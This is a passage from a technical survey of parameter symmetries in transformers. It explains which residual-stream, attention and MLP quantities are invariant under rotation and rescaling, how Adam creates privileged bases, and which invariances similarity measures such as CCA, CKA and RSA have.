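where αᵢ is the gain of coordinate i. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so rotating before the division gives the same result as rotating after it. The gains do not commute with rotation, because each belongs to a single coordinate, but other weights can take over their job. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses these facts to prove that the whole stream can rotate without any effect on the output. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, restate the theorem, which amounts to a recipe:

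1. Multiply the gains into the weight matrices that read the normalized vector, and set every gain to 1.
2. Choose an orthogonal matrix Q, which is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.
3. Apply Q to the output of everything that writes to the stream, including the embedding matrix.
4. Apply the inverse, Qᵀ, in everything that reads from the stream, including the unembedding matrix.

Every layer now computes the same numbers as before from a rotated stream. The rotation Q has to be the same at every layer because each layer adds its result to the stream. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) explain in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* that using a different rotation for each layer requires an extra matrix on the residual connection.

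Normalization rules out most other linear maps. For example, doubling the first coordinate turns (3, 4) into (6, 4), which is 1.44 times as long, and (4, 3) into (8, 3), which is 1.71 times as long. RMSNorm divides by these lengths, so undoing the change would require a different correction for each input, which no fixed matrix can provide. *DotResize* (2025) works with general invertible maps only by using a QR decomposition, which splits a matrix into a rotation and a triangular factor, so that only the rotation passes through RMSNorm.

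LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the coordinates from each coordinate, which removes the part of the vector along (1, 1, …, 1). According to *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024), the only rotations of the stream that then leave the network's output unchanged are those that keep this direction fixed. This is a small restriction in a stream with thousands of dimensions, and *SliceGPT* shows how to remove it by converting a LayerNorm network to RMSNorm. Subtracting the average is linear, so the matrices that write to the stream can do it in advance.

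Ashkboos and colleagues used the theorem to store the weights and activations of Llama 2 models in 4 bits. Activations are hard to store with so few bits because some coordinates of the stream take extreme values, so the team first rotated the models to spread these values over all coordinates. The 70-billion-parameter model kept 99% of its accuracy on a set of standard tasks. The small loss came from the 4-bit storage, since the rotation alone changes the model's outputs only by rounding error.

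### What survives a rotation

Take a stream with two coordinates and an activation of (3, 4). The rotation that sends (a, b) to (0.6a + 0.8b, −0.8a + 0.6b) turns it into (5, 0). Suppose that a unit in the next layer reads the stream with weights (1, 2). Its weights must rotate too. (The division in RMSNorm is the same in both versions, so the table leaves it out.)

| Quantity | Original | Rotated |
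|---|---|---|
| Activation | (3, 4) | (5, 0) |
| Weights of the unit that reads it | (1, 2) | (2.2, 0.4) |
| Sum the unit receives | 11 | 11 |
| Sum with coordinate 2 set to zero | 3 | 11 |
| A second activation | (4, 3) | (4.8, −1.4) |
| Cosine similarity of the two activations | 0.96 | 0.96 |

In the original network, coordinate 2 is the larger one, and removing it lowers the unit's value from 11 to 3. In the rotated network, coordinate 2 is zero for this input, and removing it has no effect. Both networks give the same output for every input, so claims about single coordinates of the residual stream are symmetry artifacts.

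A claim about a direction can remain true when the stream is rotated if the direction is defined by something that rotates with it. One example is the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. Rotation changes this vector's coordinates but not its angles to the activations or to the weights applied to them.

Lengths are less reliable than angles. If we double the embeddings and everything the layers write to the stream, the stream doubles in size, and RMSNorm cancels the doubling (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). The absolute length of an activation is therefore an artifact too, though ratios of lengths within the stream are not. This affects steering, in which researchers add a vector to the stream to change a model's behaviour. Yao and colleagues point out that one well-known method leaves the steering vector at its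 measured length while another normalizes it across behaviours, so the same coefficient shifts activations by different amounts in the two methods.

Researchers use "direction" for two kinds of vector. A steering vector v is a displacement, so an invertible map A turns it into Av. A linear probe reads a property from an activation x by computing the dot product w·x, so its weights w must become (Aᵀ)⁻¹w to keep its output the same. A rotation changes both vectors in the same way, so the angle between them stays the same. Other maps can change the angle. For example, if v and w are both (1, 1) and A doubles the first coordinate, v becomes (2, 1) and w becomes (0.5, 1), and their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.8. Comparing probes with steering vectors is therefore reasonable in the residual stream, but can give arbitrary results where the symmetries include more than rotation and uniform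 scaling.

An angle may be invariant and still reveal little about how the network uses an activation. Thrash and colleagues estimated how strongly a small displacement of the stream changes the model's output distribution, and found that displacements of equal size can have very different effects. They then deleted 30% of the stream's dimensions from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. When they chose directions by both activation size and effect on the output, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output distribution was 0.94, compared with 1.58 for *SliceGPT*, which uses activation size alone. Ordinary lengths and angles in the stream are well defined, but they weight all directions equally, regardless of how much later layers use them.

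### Queries, keys and values

Even angles are arbitrary inside an attention head. The head computes a query vector q and a key vector k for each position in the text, and the dot product q·k determines how much one position attends to another. As the previous section explained, an invertible matrix can mix the inner dimensions of the query and key weights, which changes every query and key but not their dot products.

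If a query is (1, 2) and two keys are (3, 1) and (1, 3), the scores are 5 and 7, and the keys have a cosine similarity of 0.60. Multiplying the first coordinate of every query by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every key by 10 changes the query to (10, 2) and the keys to (0.3, 1) and (0.1, 3). The scores are still 5 and 7, but the keys' cosine similarity rises to 0.97.

Yao and colleagues prove that no fixed inner product, other than one that is always zero, stays the same under all invertible maps, so the problem has no general fix. They discuss KeyDiff as a practical example. It saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity to other keys. KeyDiff may work well on a given model, but it can discard different tokens in two models that have identical outputs.

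They suggest comparing keys by their effect on attention instead. The measure is the average, over the queries that occur in practice, of the squared difference between the scores the two keys receive. With only the one query above, it is (5 − 7)² = 4 in both versions. In general, the measure is

d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀΩ(k₁ − k₂),

where Ω is the average of qqᵀ. Mixing the dimensions changes Ω and the keys in opposite ways, so d stays the same.

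Many current models use rotary position encoding, which limits how W_Q and W_K can change without changing the attention scores. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score between activations x and y at relative position τ is then xᵀW_QᵀR(τ)W_K y, where R(τ) contains the rotations. If we replace W_Q with ΛW_Q and W_K with Λ′W_K, all scores stay the same only if ΛᵀR(τ)Λ′ = R(τ) for every τ. Setting τ = 0 gives Λ′ = (Λᵀ)⁻¹, so Λ′ must commute with every R(τ). Because the speeds all differ, such a matrix can only rotate and scale each pair separately. For a head with 64 dimensions, this leaves 32 angles and 32 scales free, compared with 4,096 free numbers without rotary encoding.

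Engineers run into this limit. Ashkboos and colleagues could not merge their rotation into the query and key weights, so they had to rotate queries and keys while the model runs. *GaugeQuant* (2026) considers only rotations and so counts 32 angles for a head of this size. It leaves the query–key symmetry unused because that symmetry has too few parameters to suppress extreme values.

Angles remain arbitrary even with rotary encoding, because each pair of coordinates can still have its own scale. If the two keys above are (3, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 3, 0), with their nonzero coordinates in separate pairs, dividing the first pair by 10 raises their cosine similarity from 0.60 to 0.97, as before. The invariant is now the family of products W_QᵀR(τ)W_K, one for each relative position τ, rather than the single product W_QᵀW_K of a model without rotary encoding.

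The value and output matrices are the other pair with this mixing freedom. The head only averages value vectors between the two matrices. Because averaging is linear, any invertible map applied to the values can be canceled by its inverse in the output matrix. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) notes that rotary encoding leaves this freedom intact, since it acts only on queries and keys. Heads that share one set of values, as in many recent models, must also share the map. The angle between two value vectors is therefore an artifact, but the product of the value and output matrices is not an artifact once the coordinates of the residual stream are fixed.

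Researchers can also compare heads by the subspaces of the residual stream that they read from. Mixing a head's inner dimensions changes the rows of its query matrix but not the subspace those rows span.

### Hidden units in the MLP layers

A transformer alternates attention with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which contain ordinary hidden units. The coordinates matter in MLP layers because rotating the inputs to ReLU is not generally equivalent to rotating its outputs. The hidden units therefore form a privileged basis, a set of coordinate axes that the architecture or training treats differently from other axes.

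When Ashkboos and colleagues rotated a model's activations to compress it, they could fold the rotation of the residual stream entirely into the weights. To rotate the hidden activations of an MLP layer, they had to insert an extra operation into the running model, because the weights before the nonlinearity cannot absorb that rotation.

Many current MLP layers are gated, which means that each hidden unit multiplies two numbers, only one of which passes through a nonlinearity. Reversing the signs of both the weights that produce the other number and the unit's outgoing weights leaves the layer's output unchanged. The sign of a unit's response is therefore still arbitrary in such a layer, although the set of inputs it responds to is invariant.

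| Place in the network | Changes that leave the output alone | Single coordinates | Angles between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, RMSNorm with gains merged into the weights | One rotation and one positive scale for the whole stream | Artifact | Invariant |
| Queries and keys without rotary encoding | Any invertible map in each head | Artifact | Artifact |
| Queries and keys with rotary encoding | A rotation and a scale for each pair of coordinates | Artifact, but the pairs stay distinct | Artifact |
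| Values | Any invertible map in each head | Artifact | Artifact |
| ReLU hidden units | Reordering and positive rescaling | Invariant apart from position and scale | Artifact |

### Extreme coordinates in trained models

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other, which we would not expect if no coordinate were special. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why these outliers line up with the axes, since a strong feature pointing in a random direction would spread over all d coordinates and contribute only about 1/√d of its size to each.

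Elhage and colleagues studied a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates had an absolute value above 6 at least once in a large batch of text. To avoid depending on that threshold, they also measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. A bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution has a kurtosis of 3, while a vector of 100 coordinates in which one is 10 and the rest are 0 has a kurtosis of about 98. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of an activation should look Gaussian. The trained model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, which dropped to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same activations.

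They then tested possible causes of the heavy tails. LayerNorm could be one, since it singles out the all-ones direction and has a gain for each coordinate, but a model with a single gain and no mean subtraction had tails at least as heavy. Limited arithmetic precision could be another, since it might make it useful to keep large and small quantities in separate coordinates. Rotating the trained model's weights changed its loss only slightly, by less than retraining from a different random start did.

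Finally, they trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In one, all layers shared the same rotation. The rotations cancel in exact arithmetic, so this model should train like an ordinary one except for differences caused by rounding. In the other, each read and write had its own rotation. Both models reached the same loss as the ordinary model, and both had a kurtosis of about 3 in the stream. The heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates that the shared-rotation model's layers used for their computations, but almost vanished with independent rotations. The outliers thus seem to depend on many layers working in the same coordinates, and the model doesn't need them to perform well.

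That left Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, as the main candidate, though Elhage and colleagues did not test it directly. Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus tested it in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. But gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the two runs differed in more than their treatment of coordinates. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports a more controlled comparison using OrthoAdam, which works like Adam but computes its gradient statistics in rotated coordinates. This change effectively eliminated the outliers. Together, these experiments are good evidence that the outliers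 come from the coordinates in which Adam works.

### How Adam depends on coordinates

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, this moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by nearly the same amount. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Apart from a minus sign, gradient descent moves along (3, 4) and Adam along (1, 1). After the earlier rotation of coordinates, the gradient becomes (5, 0) and Adam moves along (1, 0). In the original coordinates that is (0.6, 0.8), so the rotation has changed Adam's direction, while gradient descent still moves along (3, 4).

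The difference arises because squaring each coordinate and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, points out that signed permutations, which only reorder coordinates and flip their signs, still leave Adam's step unchanged once it is mapped back to the original coordinates. For example, sending (a, b) to (b, −a) turns the gradient (3, 4) into (4, −3) and Adam's step into (1, −1), which is (1, 1) in the original coordinates.

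Singh measured how much this matters when a model stores a matrix W as a product UVᵀ. Replacing U and V with UQ and VQ, for any rotation Q, leaves W unchanged. This symmetry resembles the mixing inside an attention head and is separate from the rotation of the residual stream. The task was to reconstruct a hidden 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it. For each of twelve problems, Singh ran Adam from one starting point and from rotated copies of it.

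A dense rotation, which mixes all the inner coordinates, changed Adam's final matrix by 33.2% of its size on average. Signed permutations moved the starting weights just as far but changed the final matrix only by rounding error. Gradient descent gave the same matrix in every case. All the solutions fitted the measurements, so the choice of coordinates affected only the parts of the matrix that the measurements didn't determine. The average change in distance to the hidden matrix was −0.008 ± 0.017, so this choice did not make the answers systematically better or worse. Singh explains that no set of coordinates can be best for Adam on average, because the starting weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction.

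Singh also trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47. The two networks in each pair computed the same function at the start but had differently rotated queries and keys. After a single Adam step, their outputs had moved about 10,000 times further apart than those of two networks that differed by a tiny amount of noise. By the end of training, their products W_QᵀW_K differed by 56%. These products are invariant under parameter symmetries, so they don't depend on how one describes the finished network, but they did depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates at the start. An invariant quantity may therefore still take a different value in another training run.

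Broader rotations can also make training worse. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam performs worse after a random rotation of the entire weight space, and that the harm is smaller if the rotation only mixes weights within a layer. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) found that global rotation also hurt Adam's performance on a 125-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The models that Elhage and colleagues trained with rotations did not perform worse, probably because rotating the residual stream only mixes the weights with which a single unit reads from or writes to it. Rotating the whole weight space also mixes weights from different units and layers, whose gradients may have very different sizes.

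The default coordinates are not the best ones either. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) introduces an optimizer that uses the gradients to choose a rotation during training. On language models with up to 8 billion active parameters, it trained 1.3 to 1.35 times as fast as AdamW, a standard variant of Adam.

### Rotations between separately trained models

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that separately trained versions of Pythia-70m do not use similar coordinates, although one might expect them to if Adam favours the coordinate axes. Pythia-70m is a small public language model with a stream of 512 coordinates, and it exists in nine versions trained from different random seeds.

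McCann's main test uses sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The encoder selects the directions, and the decoder adds them up. If an autoencoder trained on one model also works on another, the two models presumably represent similar features in similar coordinates. McCann measured how well the autoencoders transferred by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the average activation, and negative for anything worse than that.

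McCann then fitted a single rotation R that brings the second model's activations as close as possible to the first model's on the same text, and applied the autoencoder again.

| Measurement, averaged over pairs of models | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance across places in the stream | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation between the activity of the same dictionary entry in two models | 0.009 to 0.075 | 0.252 to 0.437 |

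The fitted rotations looked random. The distance between R and the identity matrix was 31.99 on average, and a uniformly random rotation in 512 dimensions would give about 32.00. The eigenvalues of R also had the distribution expected of a random rotation. McCann concludes that separately trained transformers compute the same function in coordinates that differ by an essentially random rotation.

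In a smaller transformer that McCann also studied, an autoencoder reconstructed random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations almost as well as it reconstructed real ones, with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. A high explained variance after rotation may therefore show mainly that the rotation has aligned the directions in which activations vary most, rather than that the models share features. The correlations of individual dictionary entries are a stricter test of shared features, and they averaged below 0.44.

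McCann also reports that, before any correction, decoder directions from different models matched with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93, which is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. A random rotation should move the decoder directions too, and the best match among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.16. The autoencoders may have started from the same random weights, and many of their dictionary entries may have barely moved during training. The high similarity would then reflect the autoencoders' shared starting point rather than the language models.

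The tests for randomness also have limits, because a matrix that only reorders the coordinates can pass them. For example, the matrix that moves every coordinate one place along and the last coordinate to the front has eigenvalues spread evenly around the unit circle and a distance of exactly 32 from the identity. Better evidence is that R was about as far from the nearest reordering of the coordinates as a random rotation would be, which rules out the possibility that separately trained models differ mostly by the order of their coordinates.

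R is also not a parameter symmetry connecting two trained networks. A parameter symmetry relates two descriptions of the same function exactly, and this rotation relates the activations of two different networks only approximately. In the smaller transformer, McCann searched for a combination of symmetries that would make the weights of two trained models agree, but the largest average squared error in any weight matrix fell only to between 0.26 and 0.30, against a target of 0.001.

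McCann's finding mostly does not conflict with the evidence on Adam. Adam treats the axes differently from oblique directions, but it treats all axes alike. Nothing makes coordinate 17 of one model correspond to coordinate 17 of another, so we should expect large differences between seeds. In the model Elhage and colleagues studied, only 2% to 5% of coordinates had outliers in a typical layer. The other coordinates could differ between seeds by something close to a random rotation.

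If the rotation were exactly random in every direction, an outlier on one axis of the first model would correspond to a direction spread over all 512 axes of the second. This would conflict with the expectation that Adam should place the outlier on a single axis in both models. But a few axes could map onto single axes, and McCann's statistics could easily miss them. If ten of the 512 axes did so exactly, the distance to the nearest reordering would fall by only about 1%. A direct test would be to find the outlier coordinates in each Pythia model and check where R sends them.

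Researchers should not copy a direction's coordinates from one model to another, even if the architectures are identical. McCann applied three steering vectors from one Pythia model to others without rotating them, and they disturbed the outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original model. Similarity measures that ignore rotation, such as centered kernel alignment, avoid this problem when comparing two models.

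### Cosine similarity at the output

Cosine similarity is also a common way to compare embeddings, the vectors that represent words, products or users. Its meaning depends on how the vectors are then used. Suppose a recommendation system represents two films as (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a user as (2, 1), and predicts the user's interest in a film by the dot product of their vectors. We can multiply one coordinate of every film by 3 and divide the same coordinate of every user by 3.

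| Version | Films | User | Predicted interest | Cosine similarity of the films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| First coordinate rescaled | (3, 1) and (3, −1) | (2/3, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| Second coordinate rescaled | (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (2, 1/3) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

The predictions are the same, but the films appear unrelated, similar or opposite. Cain cites Steck and colleagues (2024) for the general result that rescaling can make the cosine similarity of learned embeddings arbitrary in models of this kind.

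The same can happen when a network's last step is a linear layer, as in Cain's experiment with the digit classifier. The invertible matrix changed the cosine similarity between two images by 0.13 on average. In a convolutional network for small colour photographs, the average change was only 0.05, but the lists of nearest neighbours changed about as much as in the digit classifier. The size of the effect depends on the matrix, which Cain chose, so these numbers show that the geometry can change but not how wrong a typical measurement is.

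One response is to measure angles with an inner product that changes along with the vectors. Park and colleagues (2024) proposed the causal inner product for language models. It aims to make two concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently, as a word's language and its grammatical gender can. They estimate it from C, the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, and replace the dot product u·v with uᵀC⁻¹v. If an invertible linear map A is applied to the vectors, C becomes ACAᵀ and the inner product stays the same.

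Yao and colleagues describe an objection by Golechha and colleagues, who argue that this kind of rescaling, known as whitening, can itself produce orthogonality, and that vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. For example, the vectors u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.71. If C is the average of their outer products (covariance without subtracting the mean), then uᵀC⁻¹v is exactly 0, and the same holds for any two linearly independent vectors in two dimensions. The measure is invariant, but here its value carries no information about the vectors. Whitening doesn't automatically produce orthogonality when the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions, so a fair test has to measure whether independent concepts come out more orthogonal than unrelated vectors do.

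Transformers have less of this freedom than Cain's networks because they usually have a normalization layer just before the unembedding matrix. With RMSNorm, the only invertible maps on the residual stream that can pass through this layer are rotations and uniform scaling. Both preserve cosine similarity, so the angle between two final residual-stream activations, measured before normalization, is invariant under these symmetries.

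The gains applied after normalization restore some of the freedom to rescale coordinates. Tripling the gain of the first coordinate and dividing the matching unembedding weights by 3 leaves every logit unchanged, but it can change the cosine similarity between two activation vectors from 0 to 0.8. It also changes the angles between unembedding vectors. Merging the gains into the unembedding matrix removes this ambiguity. Subtracting the mean unembedding vector from each one removes another, since adding the same vector to all of them shifts every logit equally and softmax cancels the shift.

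## What canonical correlation and kernel alignment treat as the same

Separately trained networks have no natural unit-by-unit correspondence, but their layers may still represent inputs similarly. Researchers check this with similarity measures, which take two representations of the same inputs and return one number.

Every similarity measure ignores some differences between representations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes this as choosing a group of transformations. Two representations count as equivalent if some member of the group turns one into the other, and a suitable measure gives them the same score. The choice of group therefore largely determines what a score means.

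The similarity measures in common use fall between two extremes in which differences they ignore. A measure that ignored no differences would rate a network as different from a copy with two units swapped. Mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, stays the same under every invertible transformation, linear or not. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out that in a network with only invertible layers, mutual information is the same for every pair of layers.

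### How the measures work

Let X be a matrix of activations for n inputs and p₁ units, and Y a matrix of activations for the same inputs and p₂ units, where p₁ ≤ p₂. We subtract each column's mean, so adding a constant to a unit's activations does not affect the comparison. ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M, and ‖M‖∗ is the sum of its singular values, the factors by which M stretches space along its main axes.

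Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the units in X and a weighted sum of the units in Y that correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Ys) over all weight vectors w and s.

The second canonical correlation, ρ₂, is the highest correlation between sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on up to ρₚ₁. Mean CCA is (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ₁)/p₁, though some researchers average the squares instead. An invertible linear map of X doesn't change the set of sums Xw, so it can't change the result.

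In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) treat each unit as a vector of n activations and a layer as the subspace these vectors span. They argue that the low-variance directions in this subspace are mostly noise. SVCCA (singular vector CCA) therefore keeps only enough principal components of each representation to explain 99% of its variance, then computes mean CCA. When they projected a 512-unit layer of one image classifier onto its first 25 SVCCA directions, the network kept nearly all of its accuracy without retraining.

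Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, keep all the directions but give them unequal weight. If hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum Xwᵢ, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the j-th column of X, then projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) is

PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|.

A direction gets a large weight if it accounts for much of what the units in X do.

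Linear regression predicts X from Y and reports the share of variance explained, R² = 1 − min ‖X − YB‖²/‖X‖², where the minimum is over all matrices B. Procrustes distance allows only a rotation or reflection Q, and measures what remains after the best alignment:

min ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗).

The last two measures compare relations between inputs instead of matching units. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes it as one of the most common ways to compare networks with brain data. It has three steps:

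1. For every pair of inputs, compute how different their activations are in X, using Euclidean distance or one minus the correlation across units.
2. Do the same in Y.
3. Compute the correlation between the two lists of differences, usually after replacing the values with ranks.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products between inputs, which are the entries of XXᵀ and YYᵀ. If we read each of these tables as one long vector, CKA is the cosine of the angle between them. The sum of the products of matching entries equals ‖YᵀX‖², so

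CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Linear CKA measures similarity between inputs with a dot product, and statisticians have long known it as the RV coefficient. Other versions use a different similarity measure, such as the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which decreases with distance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call CKA a dominant tool for comparing deep representations, but show that its chance-level score rises with layer width when there are few inputs. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) uses RSA and CKA to check its comparisons between vision models and brain responses.

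The table shows which changes to a representation leave each score the same. PWCCA and regression treat X and Y differently, so each has two rows.

| Measure | Reordering units | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Rescaling single units | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| SVCCA | Same | Same | Same | Same only if the kept subspace is | Same only if the kept subspace is |
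| PWCCA, changing X | Same | Changes | Same | Changes | Changes |
| PWCCA, changing Y | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Regression, changing X | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Regression, changing Y | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Procrustes distance | Same | Same | Changes, unless normalized first | Changes | Changes |
| RSA, Euclidean distances | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
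| RSA, correlations across units | Same | Changes | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Linear CKA | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |

Reordering the units in X can't change PWCCA, because each weight αᵢ is a sum over all of them. The literature disagrees about PWCCA, however, and Klabunde and colleagues list it as changing even when units are reordered.

### CKA as CCA weighted by variance

Kornblith and colleagues show how closely CKA and CCA are related by writing both in terms of principal components. Let uᵢ be the i-th principal direction of X, as a unit-length vector with one entry per input, and λᵢ the variance along it (up to a constant factor). Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y. Then

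mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / p₁,

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / √(Σλᵢ² Σμⱼ²).

CCA and CKA both add up the squared overlaps between directions. CCA counts every overlap equally, while CKA multiplies each one by the variances of the two directions.

Suppose each representation has a strong unit with λ = 9 and a weak unit with λ = 1. In one case, the two strong units have identical activations, and the weak units have nothing in common with each other or with the strong ones. In the other, only the weak units match.

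| Measure | Only the strong units match | Only the weak units match |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PWCCA | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Linear regression | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Mean CCA can't distinguish the two cases, and CKA depends almost entirely on the strong unit. The same weighting makes CKA sensitive to outliers.

The example also explains a second disagreement about PWCCA. Kornblith and colleagues list it as sensitive to linear maps, while *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) lists it as invariant to them. If we compare a layer with a linearly transformed copy of itself, every ρᵢ is 1, so the weighted average is 1 whatever the weights are. If we compare the layer with another network, the weights affect the average. Dividing the strong unit of X by 3 makes the two weights equal, and PWCCA becomes 0.50 in both cases.

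### The argument against ignoring every linear map

Raghu et al. and Morcos et al. wanted a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps, because the next layer usually begins with a linear map whose weights can undo them. Kornblith et al. accept this but argue that such a measure ignores too much.

They consider a measure s that is unchanged by every invertible linear map, and a layer with at least as many units as there are inputs. They prove that all representations of full rank (in which no input's activations are a linear combination of the others') then get the same score when compared with any third representation Z. Given two such representations X and Y, they add rows until both become square invertible matrices X′ and Y′, and let A = X′⁻¹Y′. Then XA = Y, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z). For centred data with n inputs, n − 1 units are enough. With three inputs and two units per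 network, for example, mean CCA is 1 for any two networks, unless one network has a constant unit or its two units are perfectly correlated.

The next premise is that training depends on scale. In linear regression, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error along a direction by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the variance of the inputs in that direction. If η = 0.1, ten steps remove almost all of the error where λ = 9 but leave 35% of it where λ = 1. A linear map of the inputs that changes these variances therefore changes what a network learns first, and what it has learned if training stops early.

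Kornblith and colleagues add that scale is reproducible and useful. In their experiments, networks from different random starts developed similar large principal components, so the distances between their representations of inputs were also similar. Image-processing methods such as style transfer rely on these distances. A measure that ignores all linear maps gives the same score to networks that match only in their largest components and to networks that match only in their smallest.

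Rotations have neither problem. They preserve all distances and dot products, and they include the reorderings of units that any measure has to ignore. If the starting weights are drawn from a distribution with no preferred direction, training on rotated activations gives the same distribution of outcomes. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that a similarity measure should ignore rotation and uniform scaling, but not other linear maps.

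These premises vary in strength. The theorem applies only when a layer has about as many units as there are inputs, or more. Convolutional layers can reach that width if each channel at each image position counts as a separate unit. But when Raghu and colleagues compare the same layer in two networks, they treat each position as another input, which gives far more inputs than units. The claim about rotation holds for gradient descent but not for Adam, whose steps depend on the coordinate axes (see the previous section). The premise about scale concerns how training produced a network's activations. It doesn't show that the trained network uses their variance, because the next layer's weights can compensate for any change in it.

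### Matching layers across networks

Kornblith and colleagues also proposed testing whether a measure can match corresponding layers in networks that have the same design and differ only in their random initial weights. Layer 5 of one network, for example, should resemble layer 5 of another more than it resembles any other layer. They trained ten 10-layer convolutional networks on the CIFAR-10 images and counted how often each measure gave the corresponding layer the highest similarity score. They repeated this with ten transformer encoders, each with 12 sublayers, trained to translate English into German.

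| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers, output of each sublayer | Transformers, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4% | 94.9% | 90.9% |
| Mean SVCCA | 9.9% | 89.5% | 75.9% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 96.1% | 87.0% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 76.0% | 36.9% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 86.0% | 73.6% |

The convolutional networks have nine layers apart from the final scores, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time. SVCCA and PWCCA did no better than guessing, and mean CCA was almost always wrong, which suggests that it was consistently biased towards some other layer. The theorem doesn't explain these failures, because even the widest layer has 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 units, fewer than the 50,000 images used in the comparison. A more likely cause is that CCA gives many weak directions the same weight as the few strong ones, although no cut-off for SVCCA revealed the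 layer structure either.

Without its denominator, CKA still ignores rotation but no longer ignores uniform scaling, and this version matched only 22.2% of the layers. So ignoring uniform scaling was as important as keeping the variances.

On transformers, linear CKA did worse than all three CCA measures in both places shown, though every measure did much better than the 8% expected from guessing. An RBF version of CKA reached 98.1% in the residual stream, but only with a suitable kernel width. PWCCA failed on the convolutional networks, but it was informative when Morcos and colleagues used it to compare networks trained on correct labels with networks that had memorized random ones. In later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were much more similar to one another than the memorizing networks were, a difference that ordinary distances between activations didn't show.

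In the transformer experiment, linear CKA matched 78.6% of the sublayers before the learned gains that follow normalization and 95.6% after them. After the gains, it also showed that attention sublayers resemble one another more than they resemble feed-forward sublayers. Mean CCA matched 85.3% in both places because it ignores the scale of individual coordinates. Kornblith and colleagues count this difference in CKA's favor, since the pattern appeared consistently across networks. But the pattern is a symmetry artifact, even though training reliably reproduces it, because merging the gains into the next weight matrices would remove it and leave the output unchanged.

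### Rescaling and rotating a ReLU layer

For a ReLU layer, CKA ignores rotation, which generally alters the network's function, and responds to positive rescaling, which never does.

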